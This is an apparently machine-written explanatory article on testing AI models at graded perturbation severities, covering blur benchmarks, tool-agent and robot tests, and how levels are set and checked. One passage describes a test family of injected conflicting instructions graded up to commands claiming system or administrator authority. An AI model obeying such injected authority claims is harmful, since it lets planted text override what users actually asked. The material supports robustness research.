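# Testing AI models at mild, medium and severe levels of perturbation

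## What graded perturbation testing is

Graded perturbation testing measures how much disturbance an AI model can take before its performance drops, and how far it drops after that. The tester alters the model's input or working conditions in increasing steps, usually given names such as mild, medium and severe, and scores the model on the same tasks at each step. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers, language models, agents that call software tools, and robot controllers.

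Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested VGG-16, a popular image classifier of the time, on sharp and blurred photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They resized each photograph so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, then imitated an out-of-focus lens by spreading every pixel over a small disk. Wider disks gave heavier blur. The correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses for 90.9% of sharp photographs. We can treat disk radii of 2, 4 and 8 pixels as mild, medium and severe blur. At these levels, accuracy fell to 88.1%, 81.5% and 61.0%. For one photograph in the paper, the network ranked the correct class first, with high probability, when the picture was sharp, but sixth at radius 8.

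A *perturbation* is a controlled change that a tester makes to a model's input or working conditions to see whether the model still performs the task. Examples include the smearing disk, a typing error in a question, and a delay between a robot's command and its movement. Perturbations of one kind form a *perturbation family*, and a *severity level* is a step on an ordered scale of strength. For the smearing disk, defocus blur is the family and radius 4 is a level. The *clean baseline* is the same model's performance on the same tasks without any perturbation, which is 90.9% for VGG-16. The *degradation curve* plots performance against severity, starting at the clean baseline.

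Using the same tasks with and without disturbances matters because otherwise a drop in success might only mean that the disturbed batch had harder tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robot controllers in a simulator and matches every disturbed attempt at a task with an undisturbed attempt that has the same starting state and random seed.

Most tests also need the perturbation to be *answer-preserving*, meaning that it doesn't change the correct answer or the task goal. A blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so "toad" is still a mistake. If the perturbation changed the correct answer, the original answer key would be wrong. Some tests include deliberate exceptions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven families of perturbation to school maths problems, and six of them keep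 the answer fixed. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by removing a quantity it depends on, so the model should refuse to answer. A falling score in that family has to be interpreted separately, because the correct response is now a refusal instead of a solution.

### What a single strength leaves out

Testing at several levels takes several times as many runs as testing at one, and many studies test only one. Golsefid finds that most earlier work that perturbs benchmark problems for language models uses a single intensity for each family of perturbations, so it can't show how performance changes with intensity.

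In a second experiment, Vasiljevic and colleagues gave copies of VGG-16 extra training on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs. For one copy, all the blur had a radius of 4. For another, the radius was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

| Test images | Original VGG-16 | Extra training: sharp and radius 4 | Extra training: sharp and radii 2, 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Blur, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
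| Blur, radius 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% |

The retrained copy with the narrower training scores 20 points lower than the other at radius 8. At radius 4 the two are about equal, with the narrowly trained copy slightly ahead, as it is on sharp images. A tester who had only those scores would not expect the 20-point gap.

The same network can have quite different accuracy curves at different image sizes. Enlarging the original VGG-16's input pictures from 256 to 512 pixels on the shorter side hardly changed its accuracy on sharp images (90.9% to 90.8%), but cut its accuracy at blur radius 8 from 61.0% to 22.5%. Accuracy fell on the blurred images because enlarging a picture also enlarges the blur.

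Testing only at the severe level has the opposite drawback, because it can hide how well a model copes with milder perturbation. Two of the seven robot controllers that Chen and colleagues tested, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, kept 60.5% and 67.0% of their clean success under mild motion blur in the camera image, but only 2.2% and 0.5% under severe motion blur.

### Average case and worst case

Researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to two kinds of perturbation, which causes a good deal of confusion. The first kind arises without regard to the model, such as the blur from a badly focused lens, and only some of the resulting images will be hard for a given model. The second kind comes from an attacker, who searches for a change that makes a particular model fail, often one too small for a person to notice.

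Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two apart formally. Let $f$ be a classifier, and let images $x$ with correct labels $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Let $C$ be a set of ordinary corruptions, such as noise and fog, with weights that approximate how often each occurs in the world. The classifier's corruption robustness is then

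$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big],$$

or in words, how often the classifier is still right, averaged over the corruptions it is likely to meet. Adversarial robustness has a minimum where this formula has an average. Take every change $\delta$ to the pixels whose size stays below a small budget $b$, and for each one work out how often the classifier is still right once $\delta$ has been added to the image. The lowest of those figures is the score, so the change that hurts most decides it. (Read literally, the definition applies a single $\delta$ to every image. Attackers in practice usually compute a fresh one for each.)

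A model can do well on average and terribly in the worst case. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using five severity levels for each ordinary corruption and each attack. One model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 52% on clean images from the TextCaps dataset. Random pixel noise lowered its score to 50%, while an attack that uses the model's own gradients to find a damaging change lowered it to 19%.

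But the same model scored 14.6% under zoom blur, lower than under any of the four attacks, even though the blur was not tailored to it. "Worst case" means the worst within a given perturbation budget, and heavy ordinary damage can far exceed that budget. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that new defences often fall quickly to new attacks.

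*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) advises evaluators to report both kinds of score, even when they expect no attacker, because an optimised perturbation may expose a weakness that random ones miss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) take a middle position in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They propose training models to withstand most perturbations of a given kind, arguing that requiring models to withstand all of them is too conservative and lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

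Graded tests mostly measure the average case. A good score at severe blur is evidence of how the model handles typical blur of that strength, but it provides little evidence about a blur that someone picked out of thousands because the model gets it wrong.

### ImageNet-C

Many later tests follow the design of ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. The 2019 paper replaced that first version. Researchers had been blurring test images and adding noise to them for years, but each chose their own distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set so that nobody could change the test or report only the flattering results.

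They wrote software for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, making 75 corruptions, and the software applies them all to ImageNet's validation images. Where possible, it also varies the corruption within a level, so that each photograph gets a different fog cloud, for example. The tester measures the classifier's error on clean images, then on each corruption type at each level, and then combines the results into summary scores.

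The levels range widely, from "negligible to pulverizing" in the words of the 2019 paper. This range is useful, but it makes it less certain that every change preserves the answer. A photograph nominally keeps its label however badly it is damaged, but it may no longer show enough to support that label. *SwordBench* (2026), a more recent set of tests for image models, leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth level because the damage there often hides the object.

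The design also includes a rule about training. The 2018 version barred networks from training on any of the 75 corruptions. In places, the 2019 version only discourages this and asks anyone who does it to say so. It permits training on other distortions and supplies four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development. The purpose was to measure how a classifier handles types of damage it has not seen before. The paper points out that people do this easily whenever a new Instagram filter appears.

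Results from *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) show how much the rule matters. The study used small pictures in ten classes and three levels of Gaussian blur, called mild, moderate and strong. Its classifier scored about 93% on clean pictures. After training on clean pictures alone, it scored only about 20% at the strongest blur, where guessing would score 10%. Blurring just 10 to 20% of the training pictures in the same way raised that score above 80%. This fix takes little effort and works very well for an engineer who knows which blur to expect, but the 80% is much weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle unfamiliar damage. The copy of VGG-16 trained on all four radii of defocus blur did slightly worse than the original on horizontal motion blur, at 80.7% against 83.3%.

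In the first ImageNet-C results, error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early deep classifier, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. Error on corrupted images also fell, but corruption added nearly the same amount of error for both models. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from better accuracy on clean images.

### From photographs to text, tools and robots

Little in this design is specific to images. It needs a set of related changes, an order of strength and a clean baseline, and researchers have since found all three in other domains. For language models, the perturbations include misspellings, rewordings and irrelevant sentences. Golsefid expands 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests at five levels. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that even typing errors and altered spacing lower accuracy by several points, with comparable drops for Claude Opus 4.5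 and open-weight models.

For agents that call software tools, the tester can garble a tool's name, make the user's request less clear or corrupt the tool's output. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses light, medium and heavy versions of the same clean tasks. Average success across seven models falls from 0.979 on the clean tasks to 0.491 on the heavy versions. In robotics, *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware set-up over five levels. Average success falls only from 0.932 to 0.914 at the mildest level, but drops to 0.509 at the most severe.

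An early test of tool use shows why readers should be wary of the middle of the scale. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a set of tools and a user's request, and checked whether they picked the right tool. The slight level put typing errors in some names of tools or their parameters. The medium level reversed names or replaced them with random letters. The heavy level shuffled names among the tools in some cases, so that a name could describe the wrong tool, and in others added new parameters that the model had to fill in. The descriptions of what each tool did stayed accurate.

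GPT-4 chose correctly in 80.0% of clean cases, 84.3% of medium ones and 60.0% of heavy ones. People doing the same tasks scored 88.6% on both clean and medium cases and 85.7% on heavy ones, so the heavy cases were still quite solvable. The heavy level is arguably a partly different kind of perturbation and not just a stronger one, because a swapped name misleads while a random one only fails to help. Still, a tester who stopped at medium would have seen the model do better with perturbation than without it, and would have missed the drop at the heavy level.

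## How mild, medium and severe levels are set

No standard defines "mild", "medium" or "severe", so each tester decides what the words mean for each perturbation family. A score at medium severity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester chose medium. Testers can base the levels on the perturbation software's settings, the number of separate operations applied, the measured change in the input, how much a person can still see, or how badly a reference model or person performs.

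### Fixed parameters

Most perturbation software has an adjustable setting, such as the width of a blur or the length of a delay. The simplest way to set levels is to choose three values in advance and use them for every input. Chen and colleagues do this for all 22 perturbation families in their robot tests. For motion blur, the setting is the width of the kernel, a small grid of weights used to average neighbouring pixels. The three widths are 5, 9 and 15 pixels, and a wider kernel blurs the camera image more. The table gives some of the other settings.

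| Perturbation family | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur (kernel width) | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Image noise (normalised standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression (quality setting) | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Occlusion (share of the image covered) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Typing errors in the instruction (chance per character) | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| Delayed commands (time steps) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
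| Missing body readings (chance of loss, and what fills the gap) | 10%, previous reading | 50%, zero | 100%, zero |

The advantage is that anyone with the settings, the task list and the random seeds can recreate the same three conditions exactly, with almost no effort.

A setting specifies what the software does to an input, but the effect varies from input to input. A 15-pixel smear hides more of a small picture than of a large one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fixed increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Some pictures in a "severe" batch may therefore be easier to see than the originals.

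Settings that apply errors at random can also leave some inputs unchanged. If a mild setting gives each character of an instruction an independent 3% chance of corruption, a 40-character instruction has a chance of $0.97^{40}$, or about 30%, of containing no errors. Many of the mild cases would then be clean cases. Chen and colleagues use the severity level only as a label for the setting and measure the setting's harm by the success rate.

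### Stacked operations

Changes to a tool call often can't be set by a number, since there is no obvious way to measure how poorly a new name describes a tool. Zheng and colleagues build their levels from small operations, such as renaming a tool, dropping a field from its output or adding a contradictory constraint to the user's request. Each operation has a strength score based on how much information it degrades. Renaming "get_weather" to another readable name scores low, while renaming it to an opaque internal code scores higher.

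The mild recipe uses one weak operation. The medium recipe uses a stronger operation, or the mild one plus an "amplifier" that strengthens its effect. The severe recipe uses the strongest operation available, often the medium one with more amplifiers. For perturbations of the request, the tool's output and the runtime conditions, a recipe's severity is the sum of its operations' scores. For perturbations of the tool list, the software combines these scores with direct measurements, including how much of a tool's description survives and how closely neighbouring tools now resemble each other.

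Before any model is tested, a program computes the severity of every recipe and checks that severity increases from mild to medium to severe. It also checks that the mild score is above zero and that each recipe stays within its subtype of perturbation. If a recipe fails any of these checks, the program stops with an error and produces no test cases.

This check catches mistakes in assembling the recipes, such as a medium recipe that is accidentally stronger than the severe one. It can't catch a badly judged score, because the test's designers also set the scores. Adding the scores further assumes that the harms add up. But once one operation has removed the field that holds the answer, cutting the rest of the output short may do little extra harm, even though the total score still rises.

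A more severe recipe can make a case easier. Zheng and colleagues found that models could classify some severe runtime failures more easily than milder ones. The severe versions contained an explicit failure, while the milder ones mixed stale or partial results and were more ambiguous. The check therefore guarantees that the recipes are ordered by nominal strength, but not that accuracy will fall at each step.

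### Measured change

Golsefid has a language model write the perturbed versions of each maths problem, and a model that receives a request for a level-3 rewording may deliver something milder or harsher. The level therefore depends on a measurement of the finished text. If the generator aimed at level 3 but the text measures as level 2, it goes into level 2. For five of the seven perturbation families, the measurement is

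$$\text{change} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters in the original and the perturbed text, and $T$ is the number of characters in both texts together. Two identical texts score 0, and two texts with nothing in common score 1.

Two perturbations can have the same change score even though few people would call them equally severe. If a 60-character question is reworded at the same length and 30 characters still match, then $M = 30$, $T = 120$ and the change is 0.5. If the question is left as it was and 120 characters of irrelevant text are added, then $M = 60$, $T = 240$ and the change is again 0.5. A single set of cut-offs for all families would therefore make little sense. Golsefid uses separate cut-offs for each family and also requires padded texts to reach a set ratio of new length to old.

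The measurement takes little computation, is repeatable, and removes the mismatch between the severity the tester requested and the severity the generator delivered. However, it does not account for meaning. Separate checks confirm that the problem still has the same answer, but among the texts that pass, the number of changed characters is at best a rough guide to difficulty. Setting out a problem as a list may change more characters than adding one plausible but irrelevant price, even though the price may make the problem harder.

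The weakness of character counts is clearest with conflicting instructions. A count would put a sentence that starts with "perhaps" at the same level as one of equal length that starts with "Administrator:". Golsefid instead grades these instructions by their wording. From mildest to most severe, the scale is a mild suggestion, a hint at the wrong operation, an explicit "ignore", a command that claims system authority and a command that claims an administrator's authority.

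Sorting texts into levels by the result can also mean that some source problems contribute more texts to one level than to another, so the levels are less directly comparable than they are with fixed settings.

### Perceived loss

Shen and colleagues measure severity by how much a human viewer loses. They start from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an established measure of picture quality that compares a damaged picture with its original. VIF splits each picture into coarse and fine detail and treats the human visual system as a noisy channel. It estimates how much information gets through that channel from the damaged picture, and divides this by the amount that gets through from the original. A VIF of 1 means that the viewer loses nothing, and a VIF of 0 means that nothing gets through. The value can exceed 1 if the change improves the picture. Shen and colleagues define visual change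 as

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}),$$

so an improvement counts as no change and a total loss counts as 1. In their examples, a trace of frost on a photograph gives a visual change of 0.005, and two heavier coatings give 0.71 and 0.96.

The method has no fixed levels. The software picks photographs and settings at random, calculates the visual change for each damaged picture, and sorts the pictures into 40 narrow bins. The tester measures the model's accuracy in each bin and fits a smooth curve through the points. The area under the curve is the model's average accuracy over the whole range, with every degree of visual loss counting equally. A tester who wanted three named levels could set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, for example, and "medium" would then mean the same estimated visual loss for frost as for blur.

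Shen and colleagues also measured how much of this range ImageNet-C's five levels cover for nine types of corruption. They counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. Coverage ranged from 33.3% for motion blur and frosted-glass blur to 59.0% for brightness. Their random sampling covered between 59.0% and 100% of the range with a fifth as many pictures. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, so even its mildest noise removes about half of the information available to a viewer, as measured by VIF.

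Gaps like these can change a ranking. One version of ResNet-50 was more accurate than a differently trained version on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures, but had a lower average accuracy over the full range.

The study compared models with 7,718 people recruited online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and assigned it to one of 16 categories. About 70,000 answers on damaged pictures gave a human accuracy curve for each of 14 corruption types. None of the 21 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur.

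One of the study's scores is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. A standard ResNet-50 scored 52% for frost and 57% for frosted-glass blur. Further training on pictures from the new test raised those scores to 69% and 77%. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people, but only beyond a visual change of 0.85, where human accuracy was already falling fast.

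VIF suits damage that weakens detail or adds noise pixel by pixel. It can't grade a rotated picture, a moved camera or a reworded question. The fitted curve is also constrained never to rise, so it would hide a case where a model really does better at a harsher level.

A more basic limit is that the scale is based on human perception, so equal visual change does not mean equal difficulty for a model. At the same level of visual change, people coped about equally well with Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, but models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise when the visual change exceeded 0.8.

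Testers can also ask people how bad a picture looks. In KADID-10k, a collection of deliberately damaged pictures, the settings for 25 types of distortion were chosen so that five levels would look evenly spaced. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) reports that ratings from the public support this on average. Mean quality falls from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01, or about half a point per step. For three of the 25 types, though, people rated at least one level higher than the milder level before it. The ratings also measure only how good a picture looks, and a picture can look very bad while its subject stays obvious.

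### Calibration by performance

Testers can also choose levels to produce the performance they want. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in image models' training data. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The researchers set the strongest of five levels so that either people or ViT-B, a common image classifier, did no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 categories. They chose the other levels so that accuracy would decline gradually from near-perfect.

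Testers can set the levels by trying a distortion of adjustable strength on a reference person or model. The resulting scale covers the whole range from easy to impossible for that reference, with few levels wasted on pictures that everyone gets right. Researchers who study human perception have long set up experiments this way.

Choosing the levels so that a reference model's accuracy declines smoothly makes the test somewhat circular, because that model's smooth decline is then not a finding. The test can only show how other models differ from the reference.

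The levels can also become outdated as models improve. The best models that Li and colleagues tested already matched or beat the best human participants, and a level that reduces ViT-B to guessing may not be severe for a stronger model. Resetting the levels for each new model would restore the full range, but old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Chance-level accuracy in one model also doesn't show whether the picture still contains enough information for anyone to answer.

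### Ordered, but not evenly spaced

The three levels are ordered by the tester's own measure of harshness, but the sizes of the gaps between them are much less meaningful. In the robot settings above, the noise rises in equal steps, the covered share of the image doubles each time, and the blur kernel grows by 4 pixels and then by 6. We can't infer from these patterns how much harder the task gets from one level to the next.

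Suppose a robot controller works with blur kernels of up to 8 pixels and fails with larger ones. With levels at 5, 9 and 15 pixels, it passes mild and fails medium. If the test's designers had chosen 3, 7 and 15 pixels instead, it would have passed medium too.

Even when levels are evenly spaced by visual change, human accuracy can drop by very different amounts from one level to the next. Shen and colleagues found that it falls slowly as visual change increases, up to a turning point, and then falls quickly.

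Comparing different perturbation families is harder still. Chen and colleagues define "medium" blur as a 9-pixel kernel and "medium" noise as a standard deviation of 0.03, and there is no way to convert one into the other. One controller, UniVLA, kept only 2.3% of its clean success under motion blur, averaged over the three levels, but at least 57.6% under noise. UniVLA could be unusually weak against blur, or the blur settings could be harsher than the noise settings, and the labels aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

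Comparing models is more informative when they face the same perturbation at the same settings. The best controller kept 68.6% of its clean success under the same blur as UniVLA, so these settings did not severely degrade every model, and UniVLA does look unusually weak.

### More of the same change, or a different one

Using a severity scale also assumes that the severe level applies more of the same perturbation as the mild level. Some scales clearly meet this condition. Chen and colleagues, for example, drop 5%, 10% or 20% of the commands sent to the robot and replace each with a zero command, so the levels differ only in how often commands are dropped.

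For the missing body readings in the table, both the share of readings lost and the way the gaps are filled change between the mild and medium levels. The controller uses these readings, known as proprioception, to track the robot's joints and the position of its gripper. At the mild level, 10% of the readings go missing and the previous reading fills each gap, which is out of date but usually close. At the medium level, 50% go missing and a zero fills each gap, which can be badly wrong. If success drops between the two levels, the cause could be the fivefold rise in losses, the switch to zeros, or both. A tester could separate these causes by also testing 10% losses filled with zeros and 50% losses filled with previous readings.

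The medium and severe levels use the same rule for filling gaps, but the readings flicker at medium and are constantly zero at severe. A constant is arguably easier for a model to ignore. Four of the seven controllers held roughly steady or improved slightly as the level rose, perhaps for that reason or because they make little use of the readings.

The tool tests of Ye and colleagues misspell names at the mild level, reverse them or replace them with random strings at medium, and shuffle names or add extra parameters at severe. The levels are therefore different kinds of change, not increasing amounts of one, and scores don't always fall from one level to the next. GPT-4 chose the right tool in 77% of mild cases and 84% of medium ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo in 59% and 70%. Ye and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty at the mild level to models correcting the misspelt names. Given a tool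 listed as "predOict_aTge", the models called "predict_age", which wasn't on the list, so the call failed. A random string gives a model no spelling to correct. At the mild level, spelling corrections made up 29% of GPT-4's errors in choosing a tool and 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

The paper ranks a fourth level above severe. This level combines one perturbation of the tool names with one of the parameter names, each drawn from any of the other three levels. A case with two mild changes can therefore rank above a severe one. GPT-4 got the whole call right, including the parameter values, in 30.5% of cases at the fourth level but only 25.2% of severe cases.

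Another experiment with names suggests that the amount of a perturbation can be completely unrelated to its kind. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested AgentLM-7B, a language model that shops on a simulated website using two actions called "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5, and swapping the two original names cut it to zero. On those figures alone, the swap looks like a slightly stronger form of renaming.

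Tajdini and colleagues then trained the model to choose the same actions regardless of which neutral names the actions had. Its reward rose to 76.0 with "find" and "press" but stayed at zero with the swapped names. The training almost removed the harm from unfamiliar names but did nothing against misleading ones, so it makes more sense to treat them as two perturbation families than as two levels of one.

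The line between a difference in amount and a difference in kind isn't always sharp. If a tester keeps adding typing errors to a tool's name, the name eventually becomes a random string, but no single error marks the point where that happens. A workable rule is that levels differ in amount if one number can describe the whole scale while everything else stays fixed.

Golsefid's unanswerable questions don't follow this rule. Their five levels are five reasons why a question has no answer: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise. The paper presents the numbering as an index, not a measured scale. But it also pools these questions with the other families in one overall curve, which drops steeply at level 5, mainly because of the impossible premises. Someone who saw only the pooled curve could easily mistake the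 drop for the effect of heavier noise or rewording.

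## Whether severe cases can still be solved

A severe perturbation can remove the information that a task depends on. With enough blur, for example, nobody can tell a picture of a frog from one of a toad. If a classifier then answers "toad" for a frog, the test records a failure, even though the answer doesn't show a weakness in the classifier.

If only a share $s$ of the severe cases is solvable and guessing never works, no model can score above $s$. A model that scores 30% at a level where 35% of the cases are solvable has solved about 86% of the solvable cases. If all the cases were solvable, the same 30% would be a poor result. The degradation curve looks the same either way, so the tester needs separate evidence of how many cases are solvable.

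### Missing evidence in tool outputs

Zheng and colleagues looked for such evidence in the hardest of their 14 kinds of perturbation for tool-using agents. After the agent calls a tool, the software removes part of the tool's output, such as background details, some of the results or a field with an important value. The agent must still report the result contained in the complete output. Only 14.2% of attempts succeeded, averaged over seven models and three severity levels.

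Whether an agent can recover missing tool output depends on what is missing. In one of the clean tasks, the request is for a metro route from a hotel to an expo, and the tool returns the start, the destination, the mode of travel, the distance (9 km) and the journey time (22 minutes). If the mode of travel were missing, the agent could copy it from the request, but it would probably have nowhere to find a missing journey time.

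The researchers counted the cases that at least one of the seven models solved. They also had a human annotator judge whether the clean answer was recoverable fully, partly or not at all from each of a sample of 60 damaged outputs.

| Severity level | At least one model solved it | Annotator found the answer at least partly recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
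| Medium | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Severe | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that systematically unrecoverable tasks do not explain the failures, and that models recover evidence less well than people do. This is fairly convincing at the mild level, where the annotator could get something from every output and the models together solved fewer than half the cases.

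The claim that cases remain solvable is much less convincing at the severe level, where the annotator found nothing to recover in 13 of 20 outputs, leaving 35% at least partly recoverable. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The 35% also includes partial recoveries, which the paper doesn't report separately, and models get no credit for partial answers, so the share of severe cases that a perfect agent could pass may be well below 35%.

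However, some cases that the annotator rejected may be solvable, because the annotator judged from the tool's output alone, while the models could also use the original request. The audit can't show how many such cases there are.

The paper also compares the annotator's total over all three levels, 68.3%, with the 27.8% success rate of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison overstates the gap because only the human figure includes partial answers.

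### What one model's success proves

If some model has solved a case, the case is usually solvable, but counting such cases can greatly overestimate or underestimate how many are solvable.

The mild cases show how the share of cases shown to be solvable can be too low. A case that all seven models fail may still be solvable by another model, so the share depends on which models are tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to solve 21 of the 49 solved cases. Without it, the share would have been 19% instead of 34%.

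The count can also be too high, because a model can be right by luck. If seven models guess independently at a question with four options, there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct. A lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a detailed record from a tool. A model may also have memorised the answer to a published test question, in which case its success doesn't show that the perturbed question still contains enough information to answer it.

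Filtering the test by this count would create a worse problem. It would delete every case that all the models fail, so the test could never reveal a weakness they all share.

### Checks on robot tasks

Checks that don't rely on the tested models avoid that circularity. *LIBERO-RIG*, the test of changed robot hardware, uses several to confirm that the arm is physically able to do the task and that the objects are in view.

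One perturbation imitates poor calibration between a robot's camera and arm by rotating every movement by up to 25 degrees. The researchers took recorded human demonstrations and turned each command back by the same angle before replaying it. At levels 3 and 5, these corrected replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as replays on the normal set-up. Each rate comes from only 20 replays per group of tasks, so the figures above 100% are noise. The tasks therefore remain physically possible at the harshest level.

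However, the corrected replay uses the exact angle of the error, which the tested models don't receive. A task can be possible for a controller that knows the angle but impossible for one that doesn't. The tasks do appear to be solvable without this information, because X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of episodes across the five levels. X-VLA commands target positions, while most of the other models command small movements.

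Recorded demonstrations also can't react to anything, so replays failed even under mild changes to how often the robot receives commands. This misled the researchers, who then switched to a scripted controller that follows the demonstrated path but reads the arm's true position at every step. They also used it for changes to the robot's base and the table height. The controller passed 50 of 80 batches of episodes.

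The researchers then examined the 30 failed batches. In 29 of them, at least one tested model reached 30% or more of its own clean success rate on the same episodes, and in 17, at least one model succeeded more than 85% of the time. In the remaining batch, four models succeeded 20 times in total, so it was very hard but apparently not impossible. These repeated successes are better evidence than a single solved case, because a model rarely completes a robot task by luck repeatedly. The results also show how weak the scripted controller was. Under some of the mildest changes in table height, it succeeded 63% of the time, while the worst model succeeded at least 94% of the time.

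For moved cameras, the researchers replayed a demonstration from each new viewpoint and used the simulator to identify the pixels belonging to each object. They flagged a viewpoint if any object needed for the task covered at least 15 pixels in fewer than 5% of the sampled frames. In total, 2,017 of 40,000 camera episodes (5.0%) were flagged, mostly at levels 3 to 5 of the test that moves the main camera and level 5 of the test that turns it.

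The flagged episodes are too few to explain the largest drops in success. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% success on one group of tasks at level 4 of the camera-position perturbation, and none of those episodes had a hidden object. A flagged episode may also still be solvable, because the robot has a second camera on its wrist that works normally when the main camera moves.

A perturbation can pass every check of this kind and still be unsuitable. In a pilot, *LIBERO-RIG* delayed the robot's commands by up to 400 milliseconds, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Corrected replays solved every delay condition, but the researchers still dropped the perturbation from the score because an engineer could fix the problem without changing the model, by having the surrounding software wait for the arm to settle before requesting new commands. This was a judgement about what the test should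 measure, and Chen and colleagues made a different one by keeping delayed commands in their robot tests.

### Checks on meaning

The main risk with text is that a rewording or an added sentence changes the answer. Golsefid kept 4,473 of 5,673 generated maths problems (78.9%) after automatic checks. Not all of the 1,200 rejected problems had changed in meaning, since a padded problem could also be rejected for having the wrong length.

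One check confirms that the new text still contains the quantities needed for the answer. In a second check, a language model decides whether everything in the original follows from the new text. The second check applies to rewordings, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and padding. It isn't used for problems that change only in layout, because they keep every word and number.

An entailment check alone would miss some bad cases. Suppose the original problem is "Sam buys 4 pens at $2 each. How much does he spend?" and the new version adds that Sam uses a $1 coupon. The new text still entails the original statements and still contains the 4 and the 2, but the answer changes from $8 to $7. Another language-model check therefore has to judge whether the added material is irrelevant.

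Golsefid acknowledges that these model-based checks may be wrong or systematically biased and still need to be compared with human judgements. The checks may also limit how severe the perturbations can be. If a problem has too many typing errors for the checking model to interpret, the model will probably reject it, even if a person or a stronger model could still read it.

The strongest of the four tested models, o4-mini, stayed above 80% of its clean baseline at all five levels in five of the six answer-preserving families. Most of the problems in those five families must still be solvable, unless o4-mini had memorised the answers, which is possible because the original problems come from a public collection.

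The sixth family, conflicting instructions, is harder to defend as answer-preserving. At the harshest level, the added text claims an administrator's authority and may tell the model to override the task. The answer key doesn't change, so a model that obeys is marked wrong. The maths problem is as solvable as before, but it is less clear that solving it is still the right response, because the added text arrives in the same prompt and a model could reasonably treat the later instruction as what the user now wants.

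### When refusal becomes the correct answer

The questions in Golsefid's seventh family are deliberately unanswerable because information is missing or impossible. One language model first confirms that a question has no answer, and another then grades each response from 0, for a confident answer, to 1, for clearly pointing out the problem. In the other families, a response is correct if its number is within 0.1% of the answer key.

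Answerable and unanswerable questions test different things, so a model's score on one kind shouldn't be used in place of its score on the other. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones and zero on the rest, while a model that always produced a number could do the opposite. Averaging the two scores would hide both faults.

A perturbation can also remove the answer by accident. In the tool tests of Zheng and colleagues, the clean result remains the target however much of the output is missing. An agent that correctly reported that the journey time was missing would fail, as would one that invented a wrong time, but one that happened to guess the right time would pass. If a severe case has lost its answer, the tester should change the answer key to a refusal and score the case with the other unanswerable questions. Current models can refuse in this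 way. The four that Golsefid tested scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on questions with essential information missing.

### What to do with doubtful cases

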